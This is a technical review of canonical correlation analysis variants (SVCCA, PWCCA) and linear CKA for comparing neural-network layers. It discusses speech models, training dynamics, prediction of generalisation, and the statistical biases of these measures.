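A high word score does not prove that a layer represents words as units, because most words can be identified by their sound from a layer that encodes phones accurately. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested this by estimating the average representation of each phone and subtracting it from every frame in which that phone occurred. They then trained linear probes to identify which of about 8,200 words a single frame came from.

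In the middle layers, the subtraction reduced the accuracy of a phone probe from around 85% to below 30%. Word accuracy kept the same pattern across layers, peaking at just over 90% in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Subtracting averages for sequences of three phones lowered word accuracy much more in most layers. In the best layers, accuracy for words of three to six phones also dropped, but stayed well above the 50% achievable by guessing the most common word for each sequence.

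This suggests that these layers combine information from stretches of speech longer than three phones, though it does not show that they encode a word's meaning. The accuracies may also be too high if the five-fold cross-validation split neighbouring frames of a word between training and test data. Huo and Dunbar do not say whether it did.

### Do the CCA variants agree?

Nearly all these results rely on PWCCA, so they could depend on how it weights the correlations. In her thesis, Pasad compared it with other variants on six models, the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec. She scored phones, words and the vectors that describe a word's meaning. The variants were:

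- the plain mean of all the canonical correlations
- the mean of only the largest ones, using just enough to make up 90%, 70% or 50% of their sum
- the first correlation alone
- SVCCA, keeping 99%, 90%, 70% or 50% of the variance
- PWCCA

All the CCA variants gave similar profiles across layers except the first correlation alone. For phones and words, this was high in every layer and hardly distinguished good layers from poor ones. As Pasad explains, this happens because the labels are one-hot. CCA can give one class a score of one and all the others zero, so the first correlation is high whenever a layer separates any single class from the rest. If a layer identifies "s" perfectly but has no information about the other 38 phones, the first correlation is 1, but the mean of the 38 correlations is only 0.03.

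For the meaning vectors, the first correlation followed the same trend as the other variants. These vectors contain shares of a word's uses instead of class labels, so separating a single word from the rest is not enough for a high correlation.

SVCCA's agreement with the other variants is informative because SVCCA discards low-variance directions. In the earlier example of layer B, a small change in the variance threshold removed most of the correlation. In the speech models, the profile had much the same shape even when SVCCA kept only half the variance, so the trends across layers do not seem to depend on very low-variance directions. Huo and Dunbar's results for phones and words would therefore probably have looked similar with the plain mean or SVCCA. Pasad did not score speaker identity, so we can't draw the same conclusion there.

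Switching from CCA to a different kind of measure can change the results more than switching between CCA variants. For phones in data2vec-Base, the scores from every CCA variant that used several correlations peaked at two layers, and the accuracy of a linear classifier followed a similar trend. But mutual information and linear CKA, a similarity score that weights shared directions by their variance, peaked at layer 4 and then declined. Pasad links the two peaks to data2vec's targets, which average several upper layers, because the earlier peak is at the lowest of these layers. Pasad does not test this in the thesis by retraining data2vec with other targets, so the explanation is as uncertain as the one about HuBERT's loss was before 2025.

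### Why Pasad chose PWCCA

Pasad notes that researchers have not agreed on a preferred CCA variant. She valued PWCCA because it needs no extra settings and is more robust to chance correlations. After the comparison, she recommended either PWCCA or the plain mean, which also needs no extra settings.

Her comparison gives little reason to prefer PWCCA to the plain mean. Since the profiles were so similar, she left the other CCA variants out of the experiments on task performance, so those experiments can't show whether PWCCA's weighting helped. PWCCA and linear classifiers predicted task performance better than linear CKA and mutual information did. Linear CKA never exceeded 0.4 for phones and words, and layers that did equally well on a task could have very different CKA scores.

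Pasad also found that PWCCA profiles changed little when she varied the ridge terms between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁵. Even the largest of these values may be too small to affect directions with appreciable variance, so the result does not show that larger ridge terms would be harmless.

Speed was another reason for her choice, though the time saved depends on the hardware. On a CPU, one run with word labels took 4.3 seconds for PWCCA and 85 seconds for a linear classifier. On a GPU, the classifier was slightly faster, at 1.7 seconds compared with 1.9. These times leave out repeated runs and tuning, which would add more time for the classifier than for PWCCA. PWCCA also works with continuous properties, for which a classifier is unsuitable.

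### Why multi-resolution HuBERT improved

CCA can also help test an explanation when there are models that differ in only one part of their design. Multi-resolution HuBERT processes speech at two frame rates, with one frame every 20 milliseconds in its outer layers and one every 40 milliseconds in its middle layers. It also has an extra loss that trains the middle layers to predict pseudo-labels.

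*Multi-resolution HuBERT* (2023) proposed that the model stores different kinds of information at different frame rates. Part of its evidence was that a speech recogniser trained on a weighted sum of the layers gave over 40% of the weight to two of the slower layers. The paper attributed this to those layers' rich semantic content.

Clark, Cevoli and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions*, tested this explanation on released versions of the model that lacked either the slower frame rate or the extra loss. They computed PWCCA and mutual information for each layer. The table compares the word profiles with results on speech recognition and spoken keyword recognition. The task results for HuBERT come from the 2023 paper and a different version of HuBERT.

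| Model | Slower middle layers | Extra loss | Word peak near the middle | Word error rate | Keyword accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | No | No | No | 6.34% | 96.5% |
| Multi-resolution HuBERT | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5.85% | 95.7% |
| Without the extra loss | Yes | No | No | 6.35% | 96.7% |
| Without the slower layers | No | Yes | Yes | 5.82% | 96.3% |

Removing the slower frame rate had little effect on the word profile or the error rate. Removing the extra loss eliminated the middle peak and the improvement in speech recognition. Mutual information showed the same pattern for words. The recogniser's weights were correctly concentrated on the middle layers, but the slower frame rate did not make those layers useful. Its main benefit is faster training and use.

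Slowing the frame rate further, to 80 milliseconds per frame, did not raise the word scores either, and it lowered the phone scores in the middle layers. Phones last about 65 milliseconds on average, so a frame this long often covers parts of several phones.

The two models with a middle peak in their CCA scores were better at speech recognition, but not better in general. The two models without the peak were slightly more accurate on keywords. All four models identified the purpose of a spoken command with between 98.1% and 98.6% accuracy, which showed no clear relation to the peak. Clark and colleagues did not calculate a correlation between CCA scores and task performance, and four models would be too few for a reliable one.

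Most of the peak CCA scores were higher in multi-resolution HuBERT than in ordinary HuBERT. Clark and colleagues suggest that this may be because multi-resolution HuBERT had an extra round of training. Huo and Dunbar's results make this more plausible, since their third-round model's word scores rose without any change in frame rate.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the richer middle layers could explain the better speech recognition. Their comparison shows that the extra loss affects both the middle layers and recognition, but the loss might improve recognition in some other way. Retraining the recognisers without access to the middle layers would test their explanation. If those layers are responsible, most of the advantage over the version without the extra loss should disappear.

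## SVCCA and PWCCA: comparing layers during and after training

Researchers first used CCA in deep learning mainly to compare layers. They wanted to know whether two training runs of the same network learn the same thing, and how early in training a layer reaches its final state. These comparisons need no labels, so a CCA score that also predicted performance would be useful.

### Why neurons do not pair up

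Two networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, usually perform about equally well, but the seventh unit of a layer in one may have nothing in common with the seventh unit of that layer in the other. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so a given feature can end up in any of the layer's units.

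Reordering the units solves only part of the problem. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. They matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close match. The matches were worse when no two units could share a partner. For example, one network might represent human faces with six units and another with five, which would leave one of the six without a partner even if the two groups carry the same information.

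*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) compares layers without matching individual neurons. It represents each neuron as the vector of its responses to a fixed set of m inputs. A layer is then the subspace that its neurons' vectors span, which contains every pattern of responses that a weighted sum of those neurons can produce. Two layers count as the same if they span the same subspace, even when no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

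*Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), explains why it makes sense to compare the subspaces that neurons span. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, adds a constant and applies a non-linear function. If two groups of neurons span the same subspace, any weighted sum of one group's activations is also a weighted sum of the other's, so the next layer can get the same inputs from either group.

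Wang and colleagues found very little similarity in most convolutional layers. They searched for groups of neurons in two networks that span nearly the same subspace. CCA is less strict because it can detect a few shared directions even when no groups of neurons match.

### How SVCCA works

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) uses a singular value decomposition to drop each layer's low-variance directions before running CCA. Raghu and colleagues kept 99% of the variance, then divided the sum of the canonical correlations by the number of directions in the smaller set.

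The truncation keeps faint noise from lowering the similarity score. Suppose two layers of 200 neurons share 50 directions, and their other 150 directions contain only faint, unrelated noise. With plenty of data, plain CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 and 150 close to 0, so the mean is about 0.25. If the shared directions hold 99% of the variance, SVCCA keeps only those and the score is 1.

The formula in the appendix to *SVCCA* applies the 99% threshold to the sum of the singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares. With singular values of 10 and 1, the larger accounts for 99% of the variance but only 91% of the sum, so the formula keeps more directions than a threshold on variance would.

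### The Fourier method for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and the outputs of each filter form a grid called a channel. To compare the same layer in two networks, or at two points in training, Raghu and colleagues treat each channel as one neuron and each position as an extra data point. When comparing two different layers, every position in every channel has to count as a separate neuron, because the layers' positions don't correspond. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid then has 65,536 neurons, and its covariance matrix has over four billion entries.

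The Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of wave patterns with different frequencies. Suppose the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, where pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, and the network's convolutions wrap around in the same way. The covariance between two positions then depends only on the offset between them. This makes the covariance matrix circulant, so the Fourier transform diagonalizes it.

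After the transform, different frequencies no longer covary, so only channels at the same frequency need comparing. In the example, one matrix with 65,536 rows splits into 1,024 blocks with 64 rows each. Decomposing a matrix takes time roughly proportional to the cube of its size, so decomposing all the blocks takes about a million times less computation than decomposing the full matrix. The transform is an invertible linear map, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged.

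Ordinary image collections do not contain every shifted copy of each image, so the result holds only approximately for them. When Raghu and colleagues checked one channel of an ImageNet network without adding shifted copies, the transformed covariance matrix was still nearly diagonal.

### Twenty-five directions out of 512

Most experiments in the SVCCA paper used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained a convolutional network twice from different starting weights and used SVCCA to find the directions that the two versions of a layer shared. They then restricted the layer's output to the top few of these directions and measured the network's accuracy without retraining it.

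In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, keeping only the first 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons, or with the most active ones, took far more than 25. Keeping the 100 neurons most relevant to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping the directions themselves, which suggests that each direction is spread over at least five neurons on average.

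A small number of directions is less surprising near the top of a ten-class network, because the layer just below the output can influence the ten class scores through at most ten weighted sums. Raghu and colleagues found the directions by comparing two networks, without using the labels in that step, so it is more informative that these shared directions contained most of the information needed for classification.

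In a compression experiment, Raghu and colleagues compared each layer either with its counterpart in a second network or with its own network's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. Comparing with the logits gave better directions, which let them shrink each of the last five layers to 35% of its size with hardly any loss of accuracy.

### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer at successive points in training with its own final state. Layers near the input settled first and higher layers later, except for the very top ones. They used this finding to design freeze training, which stops updating the lower layers early. In a ten-layer network, for example, the third layer would stop changing after 30% of the training time. Freeze training saved computation and, in curves averaged over ten runs, appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

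Some of this pattern may follow from the way CCA works. The CIFAR-10 network that Morcos and colleagues used a year later starts with 64 filters, each combining the 27 colour values in a 3 × 3 patch. Before the non-linear step, 64 random filters already span all 27 dimensions, so training cannot enlarge that subspace. This linear step would therefore count as finished under CCA before training began.

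Later studies with other measures are less open to this objection. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) found the same bottom-up order in image classifiers. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that earlier layers converged faster at every size. In the largest model, nearly all layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training, but most layers of the 160-million-parameter model took much longer. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared sets of features extracted from smaller Pythia models and found that the first two layers stabilised during the last third of training.

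Although lower layers settle early, they may still need to train alongside higher layers. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) reports that training layers one at a time from the bottom gives much worse accuracy than training them together, because the lower layers overfit to complex patterns that higher layers should handle. Freeze training avoids this by training all the layers together at the start.

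Other properties also change in a different order. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) measured how many dimensions each layer uses. This number temporarily collapsed during training, and the collapse was deepest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model size.

### Which layers know about fire engines?

Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to locate class information in an ImageNet network. They computed the CCA similarity between each layer and the logit for each of five classes: fire engines, two breeds of terrier, huskies and Eskimo dogs. Similarity rose at earlier layers for fire engines than for the dogs. The two terriers had nearly identical similarity curves across layers, as did huskies and Eskimo dogs.

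Alain and Bengio described this work as a comparison with the true labels, but the published curves use logits. Logits are the network's own outputs, so a layer can correlate strongly with them even on images the network misclassifies.

The use of logits may also explain why the curves for similar dog breeds coincide. A picture of a husky probably raises the logit for Eskimo dogs too, so the two logits rise and fall together. Any layer that predicts one will then predict the other about equally well. With one-hot labels, the two classes would never occur together, and their curves could have differed more. The experiment shows where to look for class information, but it does not test how well CCA predicts probing performance, because Raghu and colleagues did not compare the curves with trained probes.

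### The trouble with a plain average

SVCCA gives every direction that survives truncation the same weight. Morcos and colleagues questioned this equal weighting after comparing layers during training with the same layers at the end of training. In both image classifiers and language models, many of the canonical correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off, so the corresponding directions apparently made little difference to the task.

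Morcos and colleagues also ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They then tracked the 100 directions that agreed best and the 100 that agreed worst over the course of training. The best 100 stayed close to the layer's representation, while the worst 100 soon stopped correlating with it. They called the stable part signal and the unstable part noise, and argued that a plain average of the CCA correlations underestimates how much signal two layers share.

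Their remedy, PWCCA, gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the layer's activations. They tested it on simulated layers of 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. The two layers shared a signal in between 20 and 199 dimensions, with the signal rotated in one layer. The remaining dimensions were independent noise of lower amplitude. As the share of signal dimensions fell, the plain mean of the correlations fell sharply, PWCCA remained largely stable, and SVCCA was between the two.

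A rough calculation shows how the weights produce this result. Suppose half the dimensions are signal, the noise has a tenth of the signal's amplitude, and there are no chance correlations. The plain mean is then 0.5. Each noise direction gets about a tenth of the weight of a signal direction, so PWCCA is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If signal and noise had equal amplitude, PWCCA would also be 0.5.

The simulation therefore assumes that unimportant directions are faint. Morcos and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that networks usually still work after their smallest weights are removed. The assumption is reasonable for what a typical network uses, but a faint unit can carry nearly all the class information, as in the example of layer B.

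The weighting also helped in their experiments on real networks, though less dramatically. In the comparison described next, the plain mean and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern as PWCCA, but both gave larger distances in the early layers. The plain mean also did not show that networks trained on true labels became more alike in their last two layers.

### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

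A large enough network can learn to label its training images perfectly even when the labels are random, but it has to memorise them because there is no rule to find. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with random labels, using the same random labels for all five. They computed the CCA distance, which is 1 minus PWCCA, between every pair of networks at each layer.

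In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar, whether trained on true or random labels. This is plausible because features such as edge detectors are useful in both cases. In the later layers, networks trained on true labels were clearly more alike than those trained on random labels. Two networks that had memorised the same random labels were as different from each other as a memorising network was from a generalising one.

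The memorising networks' final outputs were nearly identical on the training images, because the networks had learned the same labels, but on test images only the generalising networks agreed with one another. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) confirms that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on new images, depending on their starting weights.

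So agreement between training runs can show whether networks have learned something general, at least in this extreme case, but it does not help in choosing a layer within a network. Li and colleagues found that units matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth, and Raghu and colleagues found that two runs agreed more at the beginning and end of the network than in the middle. But in Alain and Bengio's image classifier, probes recovered much less class information near the input than near the output. The layer on which training runs agree best could therefore be one of the worst to probe.

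### A correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy

Morcos and colleagues next trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter to seven times the standard number of filters. Wider networks converged to more similar representations and were more accurate on test images. Across pairs of networks, CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues computed this distance from training images alone and suggested that it might be used to predict test performance without a validation set.

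Two details of the experiment strengthen the evidence that wider networks are more similar to each other. The researchers compared random samples of 128 filters from the final layer, which was every filter in the narrowest network but only 4% of those in the widest. They expected any bias from this sampling to make wide networks look less similar, so it should not explain the trend. As width increased, the distance between networks fell from about 0.67 to 0.63 before training and from about 0.47 to 0.28 after training, so most of the effect came from learning.

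Later work using other similarity measures found the same link between width and similarity. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed it in 2019 and also found that, as width increases, early layers stop becoming more similar sooner than later layers do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) found the link again in small networks trained on a two-dimensional classification task.

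The correlation with accuracy is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because width affects both agreement and accuracy. Anything that changes steadily with width would correlate with accuracy in this experiment, and the number of filters might predict accuracy nearly as well. A better test would compare groups of networks of the same width to see whether those that agree more are also more accurate.

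In another experiment, they trained 200 networks of identical size with different starting weights and learning rates. Clustering the networks by CCA distance gave five clusters that matched the learning rates, but many networks in different clusters had similar test accuracy. A large CCA distance between two networks therefore doesn't mean that one is better. The distance also describes the pair as a whole, so it can't show which of the two is more accurate.

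The idea behind the prediction has held up better in a simpler form. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained two copies of a network with different random seeds and counted how often they gave different answers on unlabelled test images. The test error was usually 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. Across networks of varying width, depth and other settings, R² and Kendall's τ between the two were generally above 0.85. Among only the networks trained with data augmentation, or only those trained without it, R² fell to around 0.7 and τ to around 0.6. The −0.96 might weaken in the same way over a narrower range of networks.

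Disagreement estimates the error directly, while a CCA distance of 0.3 doesn't correspond to a fixed accuracy. But the disagreement estimate is not always reliable. Jiang and colleagues' explanation requires the average prediction of many training runs to be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when the estimate would be most useful, and that checking calibration on new data requires labels.

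None of these experiments trained probes on hidden layers. The −0.96 correlation concerns whole-network accuracy, so it is not direct evidence that layer-to-layer CCA predicts probing performance.

### A language model compared with taggers

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) used layer-to-layer CCA as a substitute for probing. They trained a two-layer recurrent language model on Wikipedia for 50 epochs (passes over the data). They also trained recurrent networks, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech, its semantic category or which of 100 articles it came from. They reasoned that if the language model encodes parts of speech, its layers should resemble those of a tagger trained to predict them.

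SVCCA scores are hard to interpret without reference points, so Saphra and Lopez measured two. Their practical maximum was about 0.64, the similarity between two language models that differed only in their starting weights. For the minimum, they used the language model's similarity to taggers trained on shuffled labels, which was well above zero.

In the recurrent layers, similarity was highest for a coarse set of part-of-speech tags. It was lowest for topic, where it was also slowest to stabilise and was still rising late in training. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learns parts of speech early and continues to learn about topics for much longer. In the embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, similarity to the taggers declined as the model specialised in predicting words. The first recurrent layer settled slightly after the second, so the model did not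 show bottom-up convergence. Saphra and Lopez attributed this to using much more training data than Raghu and colleagues used for their language model.

Saphra and Lopez also trained conventional probes with a hidden layer at each epoch. The probes' accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout training, even though the language model was improving. They took this as a sign that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. They also noted that the SVCCA experiments took hours while the probes took days, because SVCCA can use the same tagger for every epoch, but probing requires training a new probe for each layer at each epoch.

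The disagreement could equally count against SVCCA. A probe tests whether one can read a tag from a layer, and this may already be about as easy early in the language model's training as it will ever be. SVCCA compares everything in the layer with everything in the tagger, including information unrelated to the tags. In one of their own results, the language model was less similar to the tagger trained on real topics than to the one trained on shuffled topics. They suggest that the model had discarded the context needed to identify topics, but this would not make the shuffled tagger a better guide to topic information. The score may be useful for following changes over time, but its level doesn't show how much a layer encodes about a property.

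### Three training objectives in one architecture

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, asked how a model's training objective affects its layers. They trained six-layer transformers to translate, predict the next word, or fill in masked words, using the same training sentences, architecture and starting weights each time. The first comparisons of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT lacked this kind of control.

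Voita and colleagues used PWCCA to compare corresponding layers on all the tokens of 5,000 sentences. With more than 100,000 tokens and 512 units per layer, chance correlations were small. Models with different objectives differed much more than models with the same objective and different starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than to the next-word model. Voita and colleagues point out that the first two take the whole sentence as input and focus on the current word, while the next-word model takes only the words so far and predicts what follows. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

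Comparing each layer with the one above showed where the models did most of their processing. The change from one layer to the next shrank steadily towards the top in the translation model, but not in the other two. The masked-word model seemed to work in two stages, first mixing in information from the context and then reconstructing the word's identity. The upper layers of wav2vec 2.0 similarly seem to rebuild their input.

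Voita and colleagues also used PWCCA to measure how strongly a word influences the others in its sentence. They blocked the other words from using it at a given layer and measured how much those words' representations changed. Rare words generally had more influence than common ones, especially in the first layer of the translation model and in every layer of the next-word model. The extreme influence of rare words disappeared when they randomly replaced a tenth of the input words during training, which suggests it was a form of overfitting.

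PWCCA measured how much the representations changed but not what information they gained or lost. To study that, Voita and colleagues estimated mutual information after clustering the representations, and checked whether the nearest neighbours of a word's representation shared its identity, position or grammatical role. In the masked-word model, both methods showed information about the word's identity declining and then recovering near the top layer. Fewer neighbours shared the word's grammatical role in the higher layers, a decline similar to what other researchers had found with probes.

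## A layer-matching test that CCA failed

Researchers who use SVCCA or PWCCA to compare networks assume that the score is highest for layers that do the same job. Kornblith and colleagues tested this assumption in 2019 using networks that had the same design and differed only in their starting weights. The fifth layer of one such network should resemble the fifth layer of another more than it resembles the fourth or the sixth. On a convolutional network, no version of CCA matched the layers much better than guessing.

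### Finding the same layer in another network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, which averaged 89.4% accuracy. For every layer, they found the most similar layer in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. They left out the logits, so each layer had nine candidates and guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

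They also trained ten Transformers to translate English into German and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders on 75,804 tokens. Each sublayer normalises its input, rescales every unit by a learned factor, applies attention or a feed-forward network, and adds the result to its input. The last four columns give the matching accuracy, in per cent, after each of these steps.

| Score | Convolutional network | Normalised | Rescaled | Attention or feed-forward | Added to input |
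|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Whether CCA fails this test depends on the network. On the convolutional network, linear CKA almost always matched layers correctly. Changing the variance threshold did not help SVCCA. On the Transformers, every score did far better than guessing, and mean squared CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four steps.

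Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, repeated the test on ten ResNet-18 image classifiers and ten small vision transformers. PWCCA found the right block 12.5% of the time in the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time in the transformers, which have 12, exactly the rates expected from guessing. Linear CKA reached 96.1% on the ResNets but only 34.8% on the transformers, so it is not reliable for every kind of network.

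An easier test is whether layers of the same network are less similar the farther apart they are. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, computed the rank correlation between the closeness of two layers and their similarity. PWCCA scored 1.00 on the language model BERT and on GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, but 0.11 on ResNet-18. CKA scored 0.96, 0.89 and 0.87 on the same three networks, in that order.

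### Wide layers resemble everything

CCA probably performs poorly on convolutional networks partly because their layers differ in width. If every position in every channel counts as a unit, the first two layers of the ten-layer network have 16,384 units each, the sixth has 4,096 and the pooling layer has 64. Kornblith and colleagues used the 50,000 training images both to fit the projections and to compute the scores.

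The earlier formula for random labels extends to two layers. If they are unrelated, the expected mean squared CCA on the n inputs used for fitting is

p / (n − 1)

where p is the number of independent units in the wider layer. When the sixth layer is compared with its counterpart, chance alone would give 0.08. Comparing it with the first layer of the other network would give 0.33. The counterpart then scores higher only if its real similarity makes up the difference. This bias could push accuracy below guessing, as happened with mean CCA. It does not arise in the Transformers, whose sublayers all have the same width.

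The extreme case is a layer with at least as many units as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no score can then be informative if it is invariant to all invertible linear maps. Take two layers X and Y, each with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n and the rows of each are linearly independent. Then:

1. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible square matrix X′, and do the same with Y to make Y′.
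2. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. This matrix is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation are XA = Y, so an invertible linear map turns X into Y.
4. An invariant score s must therefore satisfy s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any third representation Z.

The score could not distinguish X from Y even if one came from a trained network and the other from a random one. CCA stops distinguishing representations at n − 1 independent units, because centring removes one dimension. A CIFAR-10 network with 64 filters in its first layer has 65,536 units in that layer, more than the number of training images. Kornblith and colleagues thought it unnatural for a similarity score to require more examples than the network was trained on.

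### Linear CKA as CCA weighted by variance

Linear CKA does not whiten the layers. For centred representations X and Y,

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries of a matrix. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other, apart from a constant that cancels. There is another way to get the same number. For each layer, make a table of the dot products between the representations of every pair of inputs, then measure how well the two tables agree. Linear CKA is high when both layers treat the same inputs as similar. Statisticians have known it since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

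Its relation to CCA becomes clear if each layer is written in terms of its principal components. As before, λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances of the components of the two layers, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between component i of one and component j of the other. If the narrower layer has p₁ units,

mean squared CCA = (1/p₁) Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ²

linear CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼcᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Both formulas use the same squared correlations, but CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two components.

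Suppose two layers each have one component of variance 100 and one of variance 1. Mean squared CCA is 0.5 whether they share only the large component or only the small one, but linear CKA is 0.9999 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. CKA therefore barely changes when a low-variance direction is lost, even if a probe depends on it.

PWCCA also weights directions by their size, and Kornblith and colleagues showed that this makes it a close relative of linear regression. Let X be the narrower layer. Its canonical directions hᵢ, scaled to length 1, are perpendicular and span the whole layer, so each unit is a sum of them:

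xⱼ = Σᵢ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ hᵢ

Regressing hᵢ on the other layer explains a share ρᵢ² of it, and the fitted parts for different directions are also perpendicular. Adding up the explained parts over all units gives the share of X's variance that the other layer predicts:

R² = Σᵢ αᵢ′ρᵢ² / Σᵢ αᵢ′, with αᵢ′ = Σⱼ ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩²

This is PWCCA with squares in place of absolute values in the weights, and squared correlations in place of plain ones.

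A direction with a tenth of the main direction's amplitude in both layers gets a weight, relative to the main direction, of 1 in CCA, about 1/10 in PWCCA, 1/100 in regression and 1/10,000 in linear CKA. Layer-matching accuracy on the convolutional network rises in much the same order, from around 11% for squared CCA and PWCCA to 45% for regression and 99% for CKA. In these networks, what two training runs share is evidently concentrated in the high-variance directions.

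Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with probes. They made a network deeper by repeating its layers. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one according to CKA, and the accuracy of logistic regression probes stopped improving less than halfway through. These results are consistent, since layers with nearly the same large components should give a regularised probe similar information. But the comparison covers only one network, and they did not calculate how closely CKA followed probe accuracy.

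### Too few inputs, too few neurons

Chance similarity also affects linear CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the standard version tends towards 1 even for unrelated random matrices as the ratio of units to inputs grows. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance level grows roughly in proportion to this ratio when all directions have the same variance.

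Real layers usually have very unequal variances, and then the participation ratio matters more than the width:

γ = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

γ equals the number of units when all variances are equal, and is much smaller when a few directions account for most of the variance. For two unrelated layers with the same γ, linear CKA is roughly γ/(n + γ). If two unrelated layers of 16,384 units each had a γ of 50, their CKA on 50,000 images would be about 0.001, while their mean squared CCA would be about 0.33. This helps explain why CKA still worked on the wide layers.

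Gröger and colleagues correct a similarity score for chance by shuffling the inputs of one layer many times and recomputing the score each time. They set the original score to zero if it falls below a high percentile of the shuffled scores, and otherwise rescale it so that the maximum remains 1. The method works with any similarity measure. Applying it to CCA in the matching test would show how much of the failure comes from width.

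Using too few units causes the opposite error. This mainly affects neuroscience, where researchers compare a complete artificial network with the few neurons they can record. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found that both CCA and CKA then underestimate the network's similarity to the full population. The principal components of a small sample are mixtures of the population's components. The largest components stay fairly distinct, while the smaller ones mix with one another.

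Kang and colleagues use the name CCA for a form of SVCCA that keeps the top ten components of each side and averages their squared correlations. Without this truncation, CCA between a sample and its own population would be 1 in their model, because every sampled neuron is a weighted sum of the population's activity. The truncated score is below 1 because the sample's top ten components do not span the same directions as the population's.

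The loss can reverse the ranking of two models. Kang and colleagues simulated a brain region and two models of it, one sharing mainly the region's first three components and the other mainly the next three. The second model had the higher CCA with the full population, but with 200 stimuli and 30 sampled neurons, the first model did, because sampling had blurred the later, fainter components more.

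For CKA, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, derived an approximate formula. It applies to the version of CKA that already corrects for limited inputs:

expected CKA ≈ true CKA / √[(1 + (γₐ − 1)/Qₐ)(1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b)]

Qₐ and Q_b are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two populations, and γₐ and γ_b are the populations' participation ratios. If both participation ratios are 100, two identical populations would score about 0.50 with 100 neurons sampled from each, and 0.91 with 1,000. When researchers compare several complete models with the same recording, the formula implies that sampling lowers every score by the same factor. CKA should therefore preserve the models' ranking on average, while truncated CCA may not.

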